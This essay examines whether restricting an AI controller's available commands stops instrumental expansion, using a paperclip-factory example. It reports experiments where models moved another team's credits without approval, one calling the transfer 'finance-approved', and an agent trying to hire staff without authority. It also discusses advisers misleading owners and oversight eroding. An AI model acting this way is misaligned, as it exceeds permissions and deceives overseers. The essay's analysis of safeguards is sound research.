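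Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the winning model, Claude Opus 5, broke 11 agreements with its competitors and tried to become their wholesaler in order to control them. Supplying the other machines would have expanded its business into a trade that wasn't part of running a vending machine, and the model chose this as a means of winning. The article is a brief second-hand account and doesn't report how often the model tried this or whether it ever worked.

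Managing many machines is a harder investment problem. In *AutoVend* (2026), a model manages a network of vending machines with a shared warehouse. Goods can't meet local demand until somebody loads them into a machine, and every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five models did worse than a simple rule-based stock-control program. That program isn't designed to seek growth, so the comparison measures skill. It suggests that most of these models would struggle to judge when more stock or another trip would pay for itself.

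Simulations leave out a lot of what can happen in a shop. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop, a fridge with some baskets on top, in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the products, set the prices and asked Andon Labs staff to do the physical work. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Anthropic also told it how much stock the shop could hold and warned it not to order far more than that, which limited one kind of expansion from the start.

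Claudius passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it only said it would keep the request in mind. It let customers talk it into discounts, and only once raised a price because of high demand. The value of the business fell most steeply when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes, which had become a craze among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid. It overbought to please customers rather than to build up the business. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

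The shop did better in a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, and Anthropic made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The business also grew, with a second machine in San Francisco and new shops in New York and London, but Anthropic chose the new locations because staff elsewhere felt left out. Andon Labs bought the equipment most like the paperclip factory's eleventh machine, a laser etcher that made it much easier to sell engraved tungsten cubes at a profit.

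The agents often talked about growth. Anthropic had added a second agent as chief executive, which set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and told Claudius to "Build the empire". After the two had exchanged messages for a night, the chief executive announced that they had gone from nothing to "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents". But it was also approving requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Such talk is weak evidence of a plan to expand, since the agents' decisions often gave money away.

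Claudius once tried to hire someone without being asked. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, it invited that employee to become its security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage. It backed down when someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire. It also could not make payments itself, so every purchase had to involve a human. Because of these limits, the absence of machinery purchases is weak evidence about what Claudius would have bought with a company credit card.

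An agent running a café in Stockholm had more freedom. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, relays an Associated Press report on the café, which Andon Labs opened in April 2026. Andon Labs gave the agent, a version of Gemini called Mona, a budget of $21,000 and told it to run the café profitably and work out the details itself. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and got permits for outdoor seating. The outdoor seating is a small example of an agent arranging extra capacity as a means to profit.

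Mona was much worse at day-to-day buying. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu. On some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, though some of that went on setting up. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought Mona had forgotten earlier orders once they dropped out of the text it could consider at one time. An optimiser that was deliberately stockpiling might leave a similar surplus, so an owner couldn't tell from the surplus alone whether the system was stockpiling or forgetting its orders.

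### Prompts that encourage or forbid it

Other experiments have looked more directly for the behaviours that instrumental convergence predicts. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues used a test called InstrumentalEval to study whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The test has 76 handwritten scenarios in six categories, including avoiding shutdown, gaining unauthorised access and self-replication, which is the closest to building more machinery.

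*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used these scenarios to test how much a short addition to the prompt could change the results. One addition encouraged the model to finish its objective without interruption and keep control of the resources it needed. The other forbade deception, resistance to shutdown, replication and similar behaviour. Six versions of Qwen3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, each wrote one answer per scenario. GPT-5.2 then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour.

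| Qwen3 version | Instrumental answers with the encouraging text | With the forbidding text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4 billion, instruction-trained | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4 billion, reasoning | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30 billion, base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30 billion, instruction-trained | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30 billion, reasoning | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The base models, which have had no training in following instructions, responded least to the forbidding text. Among the others, the larger models had slightly lower rates than the smaller ones when the text forbade the behaviour. The instruction-trained models, for example, showed it in two and three answers out of 71. Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into gaps of a few points, but the shift between the two prompts is far larger. Refusals explain only a little of this shift. In the larger instruction-trained model,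 they rose from 12.7 to 19.7 per cent of answers, while instrumental answers fell by almost 79 percentage points.

The experiment had no neutral prompt, so we can't tell how the models would have answered without either addition. It is also hard to call the high rates spontaneous, because the encouraging text asked for much of the behaviour that the judge was looking for. The models only gave written answers, and a model that describes copying itself to another server in reply to a single question may not do so when it has a server to work with. Whether or not the answers predict what models would do, Hoscilowicz draws the practical lesson that if a sentence in the prompt can suppress the tendency, somebody else can bring it back by adding another.

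### Taking money and computing power without permission

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested what models do when they can act. Each model had a small working computer system with files, rules, logs and tools, and an ordinary job to finish. Every job had an official method and a shortcut that the prompt didn't mention.

Two of the seven jobs bear closely on expansion. In one, a team's cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The model can cut the service's resource use and request an extension, or it can move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In the other, the model has to submit a training job for graphics processors before a deadline. It can apply for priority, or it can use a larger-quota account that nobody assigned to it. The other jobs include submitting analyses before a scheduled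 machine shutdown and continuing a software release during maintenance.

Ten models did every job three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1 per cent). Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three jobs, including the one with budget transfers, produced 73 of the 86 cases. The job with the graphics processors was not one of the three, so the models were apparently more willing to move another team's money than to use somebody else's account.

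The conditions made a large difference. Each one covered 210 runs, and the results for seven of them were:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut and the official route works | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, but the job is critical | 4 |
| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Rules permit the shortcut | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut but it doesn't help | 1 |
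| Rules forbid the shortcut and the official route is blocked | 37 |

Raising the stakes had no effect, but making the shortcut useful clearly did. When models had permission to take it, they did so 17 times when it helped with the job and only once when it didn't. This is some of the best evidence here that models acquire resources as a means to an end. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also checked the records of the 86 cases and found that 83 supported the view that models took the shortcut to do the job. In 74 of those, the model had tried the official route first.

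By the same numbers, these models are far from the paperclip controller. Even when the rules permitted a useful shortcut, they left it alone in 193 of 210 runs. An optimiser with a job to finish and a working official route might do the same, because extra credits would add nothing once the job was done. The runs in which the official route was blocked are a better comparison, since a system that aimed only to finish would take any shortcut it found. The models took one in fewer than a fifth of those runs. In some of the others they may have looked for a shortcut and failed, but GPT-5.5 reported the missing credits and left the job unfinished. In the same situation, GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, transferred 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later.

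The 5 per cent rate can't be used to forecast behaviour in a real factory. The jobs were short and had a definite end, so they tested whether a model would take what it needed to finish, not whether it would keep expanding for as long as growth helped it. They also involved no live users or lasting consequences. Some models may have recognised the test without mentioning it, although only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly showed that they had. A low rate could still matter if a company ran thousands of agents, particularly as some models gave misleading reports. Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as a "finance-approved credit transfer".

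In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran the three jobs with the most shortcuts, again blocking the official route. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three remedies each cut this to four: reminding the models of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving the models an approved way to report that they were stuck. There were too few runs to tell which remedy works best. Most of the remaining cases were budget transfers, where the model still had a tool that could move the credits and solve the problem at once.

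## The objection that designers choose the available actions

The models that moved another team's cloud credits had a tool for moving credits but no permission to move that team's. Someone who objects that designers choose the available actions would say the tool fully explains what happened. If the designers had left it out, the models could not have moved the credits, whatever they were trying to achieve.

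### The case for the objection

The chess program that cannot search for wins outside chess is the simplest example. Broersen argues that the search method makes no difference, because hand-written rules, neural networks and evolutionary methods all search for good strategies within a space that people have defined. Broersen also says that only the designers of such programs really have goals, but the objection doesn't depend on that.

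Broersen says it begs the question to suppose that the designers extend the action space beyond the game, because a program whose strategies include actions in the world will of course find the tactics that Omohundro described. If people teach chess to a military drone that can identify and kill combatants, they shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. Broersen concedes a lot by accepting that a system with a wide action space might well expand, and denies only that a system with a narrow one could break out of it by being clever.

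That denial has a simple proof. Let A be a set of actions and A′ the smaller set that remains after the designers remove some of them. Every plan made from A′ is also a plan made from A, so

best score with A′ ≤ best score with A

and the best plan made from A′ contains none of the removed actions. This is true of a perfect optimiser as much as of a poor one. However, it is a statement about actions, and the owners of a factory care about outcomes. Removing the command "order a wire-bending machine" prevents an eleventh machine only if no sequence of the remaining commands produces one.

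The owners can sometimes check this without listing every plan. If each permitted command leaves the number of machines unchanged in every situation the factory could get into, then so does every sequence of commands. It isn't enough to check the factory as it stands today. Telling a robot arm to bolt together whatever is on the bench does nothing while the bench is empty, but the same command adds a machine once the bench holds a full set of parts. (The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares captures this by making the available actions depend on the resources held.)

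Engineers raise a more practical version of the objection, that nobody would run a paperclip plant with one big optimiser. They would use many small controllers, each with a narrow job such as feeding wire or checking bends. Each would have only the memory its job needs, and other controllers would check its work against sensor readings and targets set by people. No controller would have enough information about the whole factory to plan a bigger one. The reasoning is partly economic. A paperclip sells for a cent or two, while a wrecked robot arm or an injured worker costs a great deal, so a flexible design that often failed would lose money.

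A narrow controller can handle plenty of variation. A modern computer-controlled milling machine makes only the part in its program, but it can probe a casting to find exactly where it sits, measure the part after a rough cut, and adjust the finishing cut for temperature and wear. It can also replace a broken cutter with a spare, and stop when it has no spares left.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a Future of Humanity Institute technical report, extends this picture to AI far more capable than people. Drexler expects general intelligence to come from a large collection of services, some of which develop other services, and sees no need for a single agent with broad goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers "bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time". For example, Google's translation system aims only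 to translate the sentence it is given, and a more intelligent translator would have the same goal. Drexler concludes that instrumental convergence applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration, because gathering resources for the long term would be wasteful for a bounded task.

Drexler also argues that strong optimisation can make a system safer. Designing a vehicle for one job removes what it would need for others, which is why a racing car can't carry a load of passengers. Similarly, if developers penalise a system for using computing time and memory, optimising it harder removes its ability to plan anything unrelated to its task.

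This is convincing for translation, but not for a controller that maximises paperclips, because adding an eleventh machine is part of that controller's task. Drexler's services are safe because their objectives, time horizons and resources are limited as well as their commands. This is therefore an argument against premises 1, 2 and 6 as well as premise 5, and it would be much weaker if the owners kept their crude objective and limited only the controller's commands.

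*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that organisations let a system make consequential decisions only after it has proved reliable in less critical ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A paperclip maximiser would therefore fail its tests long before anyone put it in charge of a supply chain.

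### Four interfaces to one factory

How well these arguments work depends on which commands the controller can give. Suppose the owners of the ten-machine factory keep the clip-counting objective and the 30-day horizon, and change only the interface. Each interface in the table also includes the commands in the rows above it.

| Interface | Commands it adds | Most machines the controller can reach |
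|---|---|---|
| Settings | The speed of each machine, within a fixed range | 10 |
| Scheduling | When each machine or workshop team does a job from a fixed list | 12 |
| Machine tools | Any program for the lathe, the mill, a welding robot and an assembly arm | 18 |
| Purchasing | Orders and contracts with outside firms | No fixed number |

The settings interface rules out expansion, since no command changes the number of machines. The controller can make at most 7.2 million clips in the month.

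The controller might still get more machines through the owners, who might buy more if it ran the existing ones badly. But to exploit this, the controller would need information about the owners, and Drexler points out that a system cannot perform a task that requires information it doesn't have. A controller whose model of the world contains only speeds and clip counts can't plan around the owners' reactions. This protection would be weaker if the owners gave control of the same ten settings to a large language model, which contains a good deal of information about how managers respond to a shortfall.

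The scheduling interface is just as safe if the list contains only production runs and repairs to working machines. But suppose there are two retired machines in a shed and the list includes the job "overhaul machine". Nobody thought of overhauls as expansion, but the controller can schedule two of them and bring the total to twelve machines. It can't expand further, because no job on the list makes a new frame. The owners could have found this problem by checking the list against the machines in the shed.

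With the machine-tool interface, the controller writes its own programs. Each program only cuts a shaft, a plate or a cam, but together the tools can make and assemble everything in a wire-bending machine except the motor. If the storeroom holds six spare motors, the controller can build six more machines, bringing the total to eighteen. It could also cut parts for a larger machine, if that would make more clips with the available motors than several small ones. The storeroom's stock now limits the factory, and the owners can't read every possible program as they could read a list of jobs.

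The same milling machine belongs with the scheduling interface if it runs only approved programs, and with the machine tools if it accepts any program. Mills in existing factories run approved programs, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about what an optimiser could build if it wrote the programs itself.

A controller with the purchasing interface can expand by placing a single order, and how far it expands depends mainly on money. At the prices used earlier, ten machines earn $110 an hour, so if the earnings go into the controller's account, it can buy a $2,000 machine about every eighteen hours at first. A fixed allowance of $6,000 that sales don't top up would buy only three complete machines. The same allowance would produce many more if the controller spent it on motors and cut the other parts itself.

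Much of the disagreement about premise 5 arises because people picture different interfaces. Broersen's chess program has something like the settings interface. The plant made of small controllers has settings and perhaps schedules. Omohundro's robot and Bostrom's factory AI have at least the purchasing interface, and in the more extreme stories they can do anything physically possible.

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a post on LessWrong, finds a similar mismatch in a debate between the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun. In Russell's toy decision problem, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards.

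According to the post, the example brings to mind two machines at once. One is a sort of robot vacuum with a cup holder, and the button is one of its few built-in actions. The other is a general servant that understands requests in English. The simple robot has no way to freeze the coffee to avoid spilling it, but the servant could, and would have to understand why it shouldn't. The post suggests that whatever lets a servant work that out might also let it work out that it shouldn't harm people, although commenters strongly disputed this.

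One commenter on *Fetch The Coffee!* gave two reasons why the simple robot is safe. People can review everything it might do before they turn it on, and they can put it somewhere they understand the consequences. The second condition matters because the same robot would be dangerous in a room where a pressure plate on the floor launched missiles. The commenter added that people want general AI mainly for problems whose possible solutions they can't review in advance. The objection seems to me most likely to fail for such problems, because a purchasing agent is useful when it finds deals that nobody has listed.

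### Harmless steps that add up

Every program that cuts a part for a new machine is harmless by itself, which is a problem for anyone who approves commands one at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the same difficulty with phishing, in which criminals use fraudulent emails to steal passwords. An attacker can have an AI system read public social media profiles, pick out a target and write a persuasive email. None of these tasks is malicious on its own, and a model given only the request for an email can't distinguish fraud from marketing. They conclude that restrictions on the model will either block legitimate uses or fail to stop the attacker, and that the main defences belong at later stages, such as email filters.

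A filter on the factory's purchases would have the same problem. The optimiser might order steel plate, bearings and a motor on different days, and the workshop also needs all of these for repairs. Objectors can answer by moving the check to the installation of new machines. If only an electrician with a signed form can connect a new machine to the power supply, the parts are useless without the form, and an optimiser that knew this would have no reason to make them.

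Drexler suggests monitoring what a system uses. A system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food. If it also called on services for synthesising neurotoxins, that could trigger a warning, even if nobody understood the system's internal reasoning.

Controlling the power connection works well for the machine-tool interface, where all the parts have to come together in one building. It works less well for purchasing, because the controller might rent a second building and hire its own electrician. Even with plain settings, two valve positions may each be safe alone but dangerous together, which is one reason plants have interlocks.

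### Bans and the plans next to them

Suppose the owners notice the orders for wire-bending machines and forbid them. The controller then switches to the best plan that the ban doesn't cover, which may be very like the old one. Alignment researchers call this the *nearest unblocked strategy*. With some invented totals, the controller's options for the month might be:

| Plan | Clips in the month |
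|---|---|
| Buy wire-bending machines | 29 million |
| Buy spring-making machines and adapt them | 28 million |
| Order kits of parts and assemble them | 27 million |
| Lease machines | 25 million |
| Run the existing ten | 7.2 million |

The first ban reduces the controller's output by only a million clips. The owners have to ban four kinds of plan before running the existing machines is the best one left, and that assumes they have thought of every alternative. Companies often respond in much the same way when a new rule forbids a profitable practice, by switching to a similar one that the wording still allows.

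The problem arises only where there are too many options to check. A designer who forbids the centre square in noughts and crosses can check that none of the other eight squares serves the same purpose. The designer of a controller with ten speed settings can do a similar check. But a supplier's catalogue has no clear boundary between machinery and everything else.

An objector's best answer is that the owners can list what the controller may do instead of what it may not do. If they leave something off that list, the factory lacks something useful, whereas a gap in a list of bans leaves open a plan they would have wanted to block. A controller that may buy only eight grades of wire from three suppliers can order too much wire, but it can't order a lathe under another name.

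An optimiser that can buy only from an approved list also can't order an unusual bearing when a machine breaks down, or accept a good offer from a new supplier. The owners will want to add items, and they have to check each one against everything already on the list, because bearings may be harmless until somebody adds motors. The objector's answer therefore works by making the purchasing interface more like the scheduling one, which gives up part of what made purchasing useful.

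Another answer is that sensible developers would abandon an objective that needs endless bans, because it is obviously unworkable. That may well be true, but abandoning the objective is a different remedy from limiting the commands.

### When people carry out the plan

The owners could also let the controller recommend actions but not issue commands. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a version of this called *tool AI*. A tool works out which action would score best and displays it, whereas an agent also carries it out. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which suggests a route that the driver can ignore.

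*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies that a route planner's directions are useful only because drivers follow them. When enough drivers do, they become "appendages" of the route planner, which changes traffic across the city. It can make journeys slower for everyone by choosing the best route for each driver separately. Similarly, a controller that can only recommend new machines for the factory still has great influence over what gets built if the owners always take its advice.

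The LessWrong post *Tools want to become agents* takes this further by arguing that a planner looks for the most effective use of its owner's resources, which include the planner itself. For many goals, the best plan could therefore be to turn the planner from a tool into an agent, or to get people to consult it often and always follow its suggestions. The paperclip controller might recommend that its owner connect it to the purchasing account, which would be sound advice if the only aim were more clips.

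A commenter objected that Google Maps, asked for the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give directions to Timbuktu, and that a tool told to do one finite thing and stop will stop. The post's author answered that "suggest a plan and stop" limits how long the tool runs but not what the plan contains. Each is right about the kind of system they have in mind. A route planner can't propose changes to itself because its model contains roads and not its own software. A planner that can represent its own software as something to copy or connect could propose such changes.

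Drexler's more precise answer is that developers should score advice by its results on the assumption that the client follows it. Suppose the controller recommends the plan that makes 29.6 million clips in a month, against 7.2 million if the owners do nothing. The owners have a 30 per cent chance of accepting if the controller describes the plan honestly, and a 90 per cent chance if it misleads them. If the score is the expected number of clips, the honest description scores 13.9 million and the misleading one 27.4 million, so the controller has a strong reason to mislead. Under Drexler's method both descriptions score 29.6 million, so the controller gains nothing from persuasion.

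This removes the reason for manipulation, but the system would still recommend expansion because it scores far above the alternative. Whether the machines are built then depends on the owners' judgement. Drexler proposes that the system offer several options with their costs and risks, but he also warns that competition may favour advisers whose messages are appealing over those whose advice is good.

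The owners' judgement may also matter less as the advice improves. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the EA Forum, reports an interview in which Narayanan foresaw AI systems that company heads could defer to on most or all big decisions. If people approve every order, the controller effectively has the purchasing interface, though an objector can fairly say that they would still be choosing to expand.

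### Pressure for wider interfaces

Narayanan and Kapoor expect systems to earn each new power through good performance. But if a controller counts only clips, a good record with the settings interface is little evidence that it would use more power well. The controller runs ten machines at full speed, as one with more sensible priorities would, because it has no better plan available. A small allowance might not expose the difference either. If the cheapest way to add capacity costs $2,000, a controller with $500 to spend will look well behaved.

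Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger if the owners expand the controller's powers in small steps. When its allowance first reaches $2,000, finding out how it uses the money costs them one unwanted machine. If they went straight from letting it adjust speed settings to giving it a full company account, finding out could cost far more. Small steps would fail against a system that deliberately held back until it had a larger allowance. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem for developers to deal with before and during deployment.

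Gwern doubts that owners will be so patient. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives what it calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can ignore its extra actions when they don't help and use them when they do. Objectors use the same inequality to show that removed actions stay out of the plan, but it also implies that removing actions can lower the score and never raise it. The essay adds the condition that the system has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The Stockholm café agent, with its 3,000 rubber gloves, shows that a real system can do worse when it has more freedom to buy.

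People who approve each step also slow the process down. In Gwern's example of high-frequency trading, if a human accounts for half the time each decision takes, speeding up everything else can at most double the speed. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that reviewing every action is rarely workable, because the reviewer either approves actions without real scrutiny or loses out to a less safe competitor.

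In the paperclip factory, the output lost to oversight depends on whether the manager approves each machine or the whole building plan. A controller that builds freely makes 29.6 million clips in the month. If the manager approves one new machine each day, the controller can make at most about 15.2 million, a loss of almost half. If the manager instead takes a day to review the entire plan while the ten machines keep running, and then approves it once, the total is about 28.1 million, a loss of 5 per cent.

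This supports Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions. Missile defence and rapid trading leave no time for a person to intervene, but a company can usually spend a day deciding how large its factory should be. Drexler expects senior managers to keep making such decisions themselves, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. The competitive pressure that Gwern describes is therefore weaker for the decision to expand than for routine orders.

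Careless companies can also lose out to competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety partly explains why the cautious company Waymo moved ahead in self-driving cars, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They say the market did not correct the problem in social media, because it was hard to trace harm to a particular product. An oversized factory would probably be easy to trace, but the effects of thousands of small purchases across many suppliers might not be.

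Drexler has since moved some way towards Gwern's prediction. In the 2019 report, Drexler argued that general-purpose agents offered no compelling value over a collection of services. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler still saw a world of AI services and thought that combining task-focused systems was safer than building one powerful agent. But language models had made general agents look easier to build than expected, and Drexler now thought people would probably build them.

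The interface can widen through a series of small decisions. A commenter on *Tools want to become agents* asked how to stop people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". The paperclip factory's owners might first let the controller reorder wire, then let it buy bearings at night when no buyer is on duty, and later let it buy motors because a breakdown had stopped production for a weekend. If the machine tools already accept the controller's programs, being able to buy motors removes the only limit that had kept the factory to eighteen machines.

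## How industrial controllers are kept within limits

A list of permitted commands is only one of the restrictions in a real plant. In a refinery or chemical works, several devices sit between the controller and the valve or motor it commands. They can reduce, delay or block a command, and they work the same way whether it came from a simple program, a learning system or a human operator.

### What happens to one command

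Consider a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by boiling them. Steam heats the bottom of the column, and up to a point more steam means more product. An optimiser that maximises output therefore asks for the steam valve, now 60 per cent open, to go to 95 per cent. (The numbers are invented, but the arrangement is typical.)

Engineers have set the permitted range for this valve at 20 to 80 per cent, so the control system cuts the request to 80. The command then goes to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that runs the same short program many times a second. The PLC limits the valve's movement to two percentage points a minute, so reaching 80 would take ten minutes. It also compares the optimiser's figure with that of an ordinary pressure-control loop and sends the valve the lower of the two. If the pressure reaches 4 bar after six minutes,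 the loop holds the valve at about 72 per cent.

An *interlock* is a device, separate from the controller, that blocks an unsafe action whatever the controller commands. On this column, one links the steam valve to the cooling-water pump, because boiling without cooling would quickly raise the pressure. If the pump stops, a relay cuts off the compressed air that holds the valve open, and a spring shuts the valve.

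The column also has an independent safety system with its own pressure sensor, logic and shut-off valve on the steam line. If the pressure reaches 6 bar, the system closes that valve, and no steam flows even if the optimiser is still commanding 80 per cent. The two systems share no parts, so a fault in the optimiser's software shouldn't disable the safety system.

An alarm at 5 bar gives the human operator a chance to act before the safety system does. The operator can also switch the steam valve to manual at any time, which takes it out of the optimiser's control.

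Two international standards cover the design of such safety systems, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industries. Both grade each safety function by how reliably it works when needed. If a function is needed no more than once a year, level 2 allows it to fail between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed, and level 3 allows a tenth of that failure rate.

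An optimiser can make this protection less effective without tampering with it. The best plan often runs the plant at or very near a limit, because more steam means more product. Suppose that under human control the column reaches 6 bar once in ten years, and that the safety system fails on 1 in 200 occasions. The pressure then rises unchecked about once in 2,000 years. If the optimiser runs the column so close to its limits that it reaches 6 bar every year, the pressure rises unchecked about once in 200 years. Engineers who add an optimiser to an existing plant therefore have to recalculate the risk, even if they change none of the safety devices.

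### Shielding

A fixed range is a crude limit, because a valve position that is safe in one situation may be dangerous in another. The problem is worse for reinforcement learning, where an agent may try dangerous actions before it learns to avoid them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a *shield*, a verified monitor that uses a model of the plant to work out which actions could lead to a forbidden state, and blocks or replaces them.

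One example is a 100-litre tank of hot water. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve, and tries to learn which water levels take the least energy to keep warm. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres a second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

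If the agent opens the valve, up to 6 litres could flow in before it is allowed to close it again, and perhaps none would flow out. The shield allows for this worst case:

| Level when the agent asks to open the valve | Highest possible level three seconds later | Shield's response |
|---|---|---|
| 90 litres | 96 litres | Opens the valve |
| 93 litres | 99 litres | Opens the valve |
| 94 litres | 100 litres | Keeps the valve closed |
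| 97 litres | 103 litres | Keeps the valve closed |

A simpler monitor that checked only one second ahead would let the valve open at 97 litres, because the level could reach only 99 litres in that second. The tank could then overflow before the valve was free to close. The shield also prevents the valve from closing when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could drain the last 3 litres.

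Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by treating the problem as a game. One player chooses the valve commands, and the other chooses the worst flows possible under the model. An algorithm finds all the states from which the valve player can keep the tank safe for ever, and the shield blocks any command that might lead out of them. The game for this small tank has 602 states. They prove that a shield built this way never allows a violation, and that it blocks a command only when safety under the model requires it.

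The shield can give the agent a list of safe commands to choose from, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe command with a safe one. Replacing commands works even with an agent that has already been trained. But an agent that trains behind such a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe commands, so the shield has to stay in place for as long as the agent runs.

The proof also depends on the model being right. If the inlet could really pass 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could put 102 litres into the tank.

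Shielding could limit the number of machines as well as prevent floods and explosions. Engineers could write the rule "there are never more than ten machines" as easily as "the tank never overflows", as long as they had a model of which commands might produce an eleventh. They could build such a model for a controller that schedules jobs from a fixed list. But if the controller can order from outside firms, the model would have to allow for anything a supplier might deliver, and a shield designed for the worst case would block almost every order.

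### AI controllers in working plants

In 2016, DeepMind and Google developed an AI system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. The operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that controlled the equipment directly.

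Every five minutes, the AI took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the AI picked the one that would use the least energy within its safety constraints. It ruled out any action whose effects it couldn't predict with enough confidence. The operators had written the constraints, and the data centre's own control system checked each instruction against a separate set of constraints. If the AI broke a constraint, the plant switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also return to conventional control at any time.

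When Google put cooling under AI control, the energy used for cooling fell by 12 per cent at launch and was about 30 per cent lower after nine months. Google had kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings for the sake of safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

The operators had learned from the earlier system to spread the cooling load over more equipment. This can save energy because the power a fan needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed can move as much air as one at full speed with about a quarter of the power. An optimiser built to save energy would therefore have a use for more fans, if it could order them.

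Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, has some of the best documented recent cases. *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article from Le Fil IA, a French news service that uses AI agents to write its reports, describes a 35-day trial at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, in early 2022. A reinforcement-learning system controlled two valves on a column that distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. The plant's owner announced in March 2023 that it had adopted the system permanently. The system used 40 per cent less steam than manual control to keep the liquid in the column at the right level, though a conventional automatic controller might have achieved some of that saving.

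In November 2026, Yokogawa made the technique a standard function of CENTUM, its main control system. The company has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, but existing plants would need the new version to use the function. The AI runs in the same controller as the plant's ordinary control loops, and operators supervise it from their usual screens.

In a larger installation, at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents jointly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply (Yokogawa, 2025). In the first results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5 per cent less electricity. These are Yokogawa's own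 figures, published while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

Shendu Zhikong, a Chinese company, sells controllers that combine machine learning with physical equations so that their predictions obey the laws of physics. Its founder, Li Hui, recalls in 新华网's *深度智控* (2026) that in 2021 an internet company wanted to make its data-centre cooling at least 10 per cent more efficient than existing AI methods could. After 17 days' work, Li says, tests showed an improvement of 22 to 28 per cent. Li now describes the product as a hub for coordinating computing, electricity, cooling and energy storage. This gives it a far wider action space than two valves, but it still only runs existing equipment.

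Other industries are buying similar systems. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes one for the petrochemical company Borouge International, and Global Cement's *Gigaton deploys AI kiln control at CIMPOR's Portuguese plant* describes one for a cement works.

None of these accounts mentions a controller that can order, install or build equipment. The controllers have something like the paperclip factory's settings interface, which has no command for adding a machine. These cases show that engineers can confine a capable optimiser to a narrow set of actions and still get useful savings, which supports the objection that designers choose the available actions. They don't show whether an optimiser with wider powers would expand, and most of the controllers aim to use less energy or material for a given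 job, not to produce as much as possible.

### The rules for machines that learn

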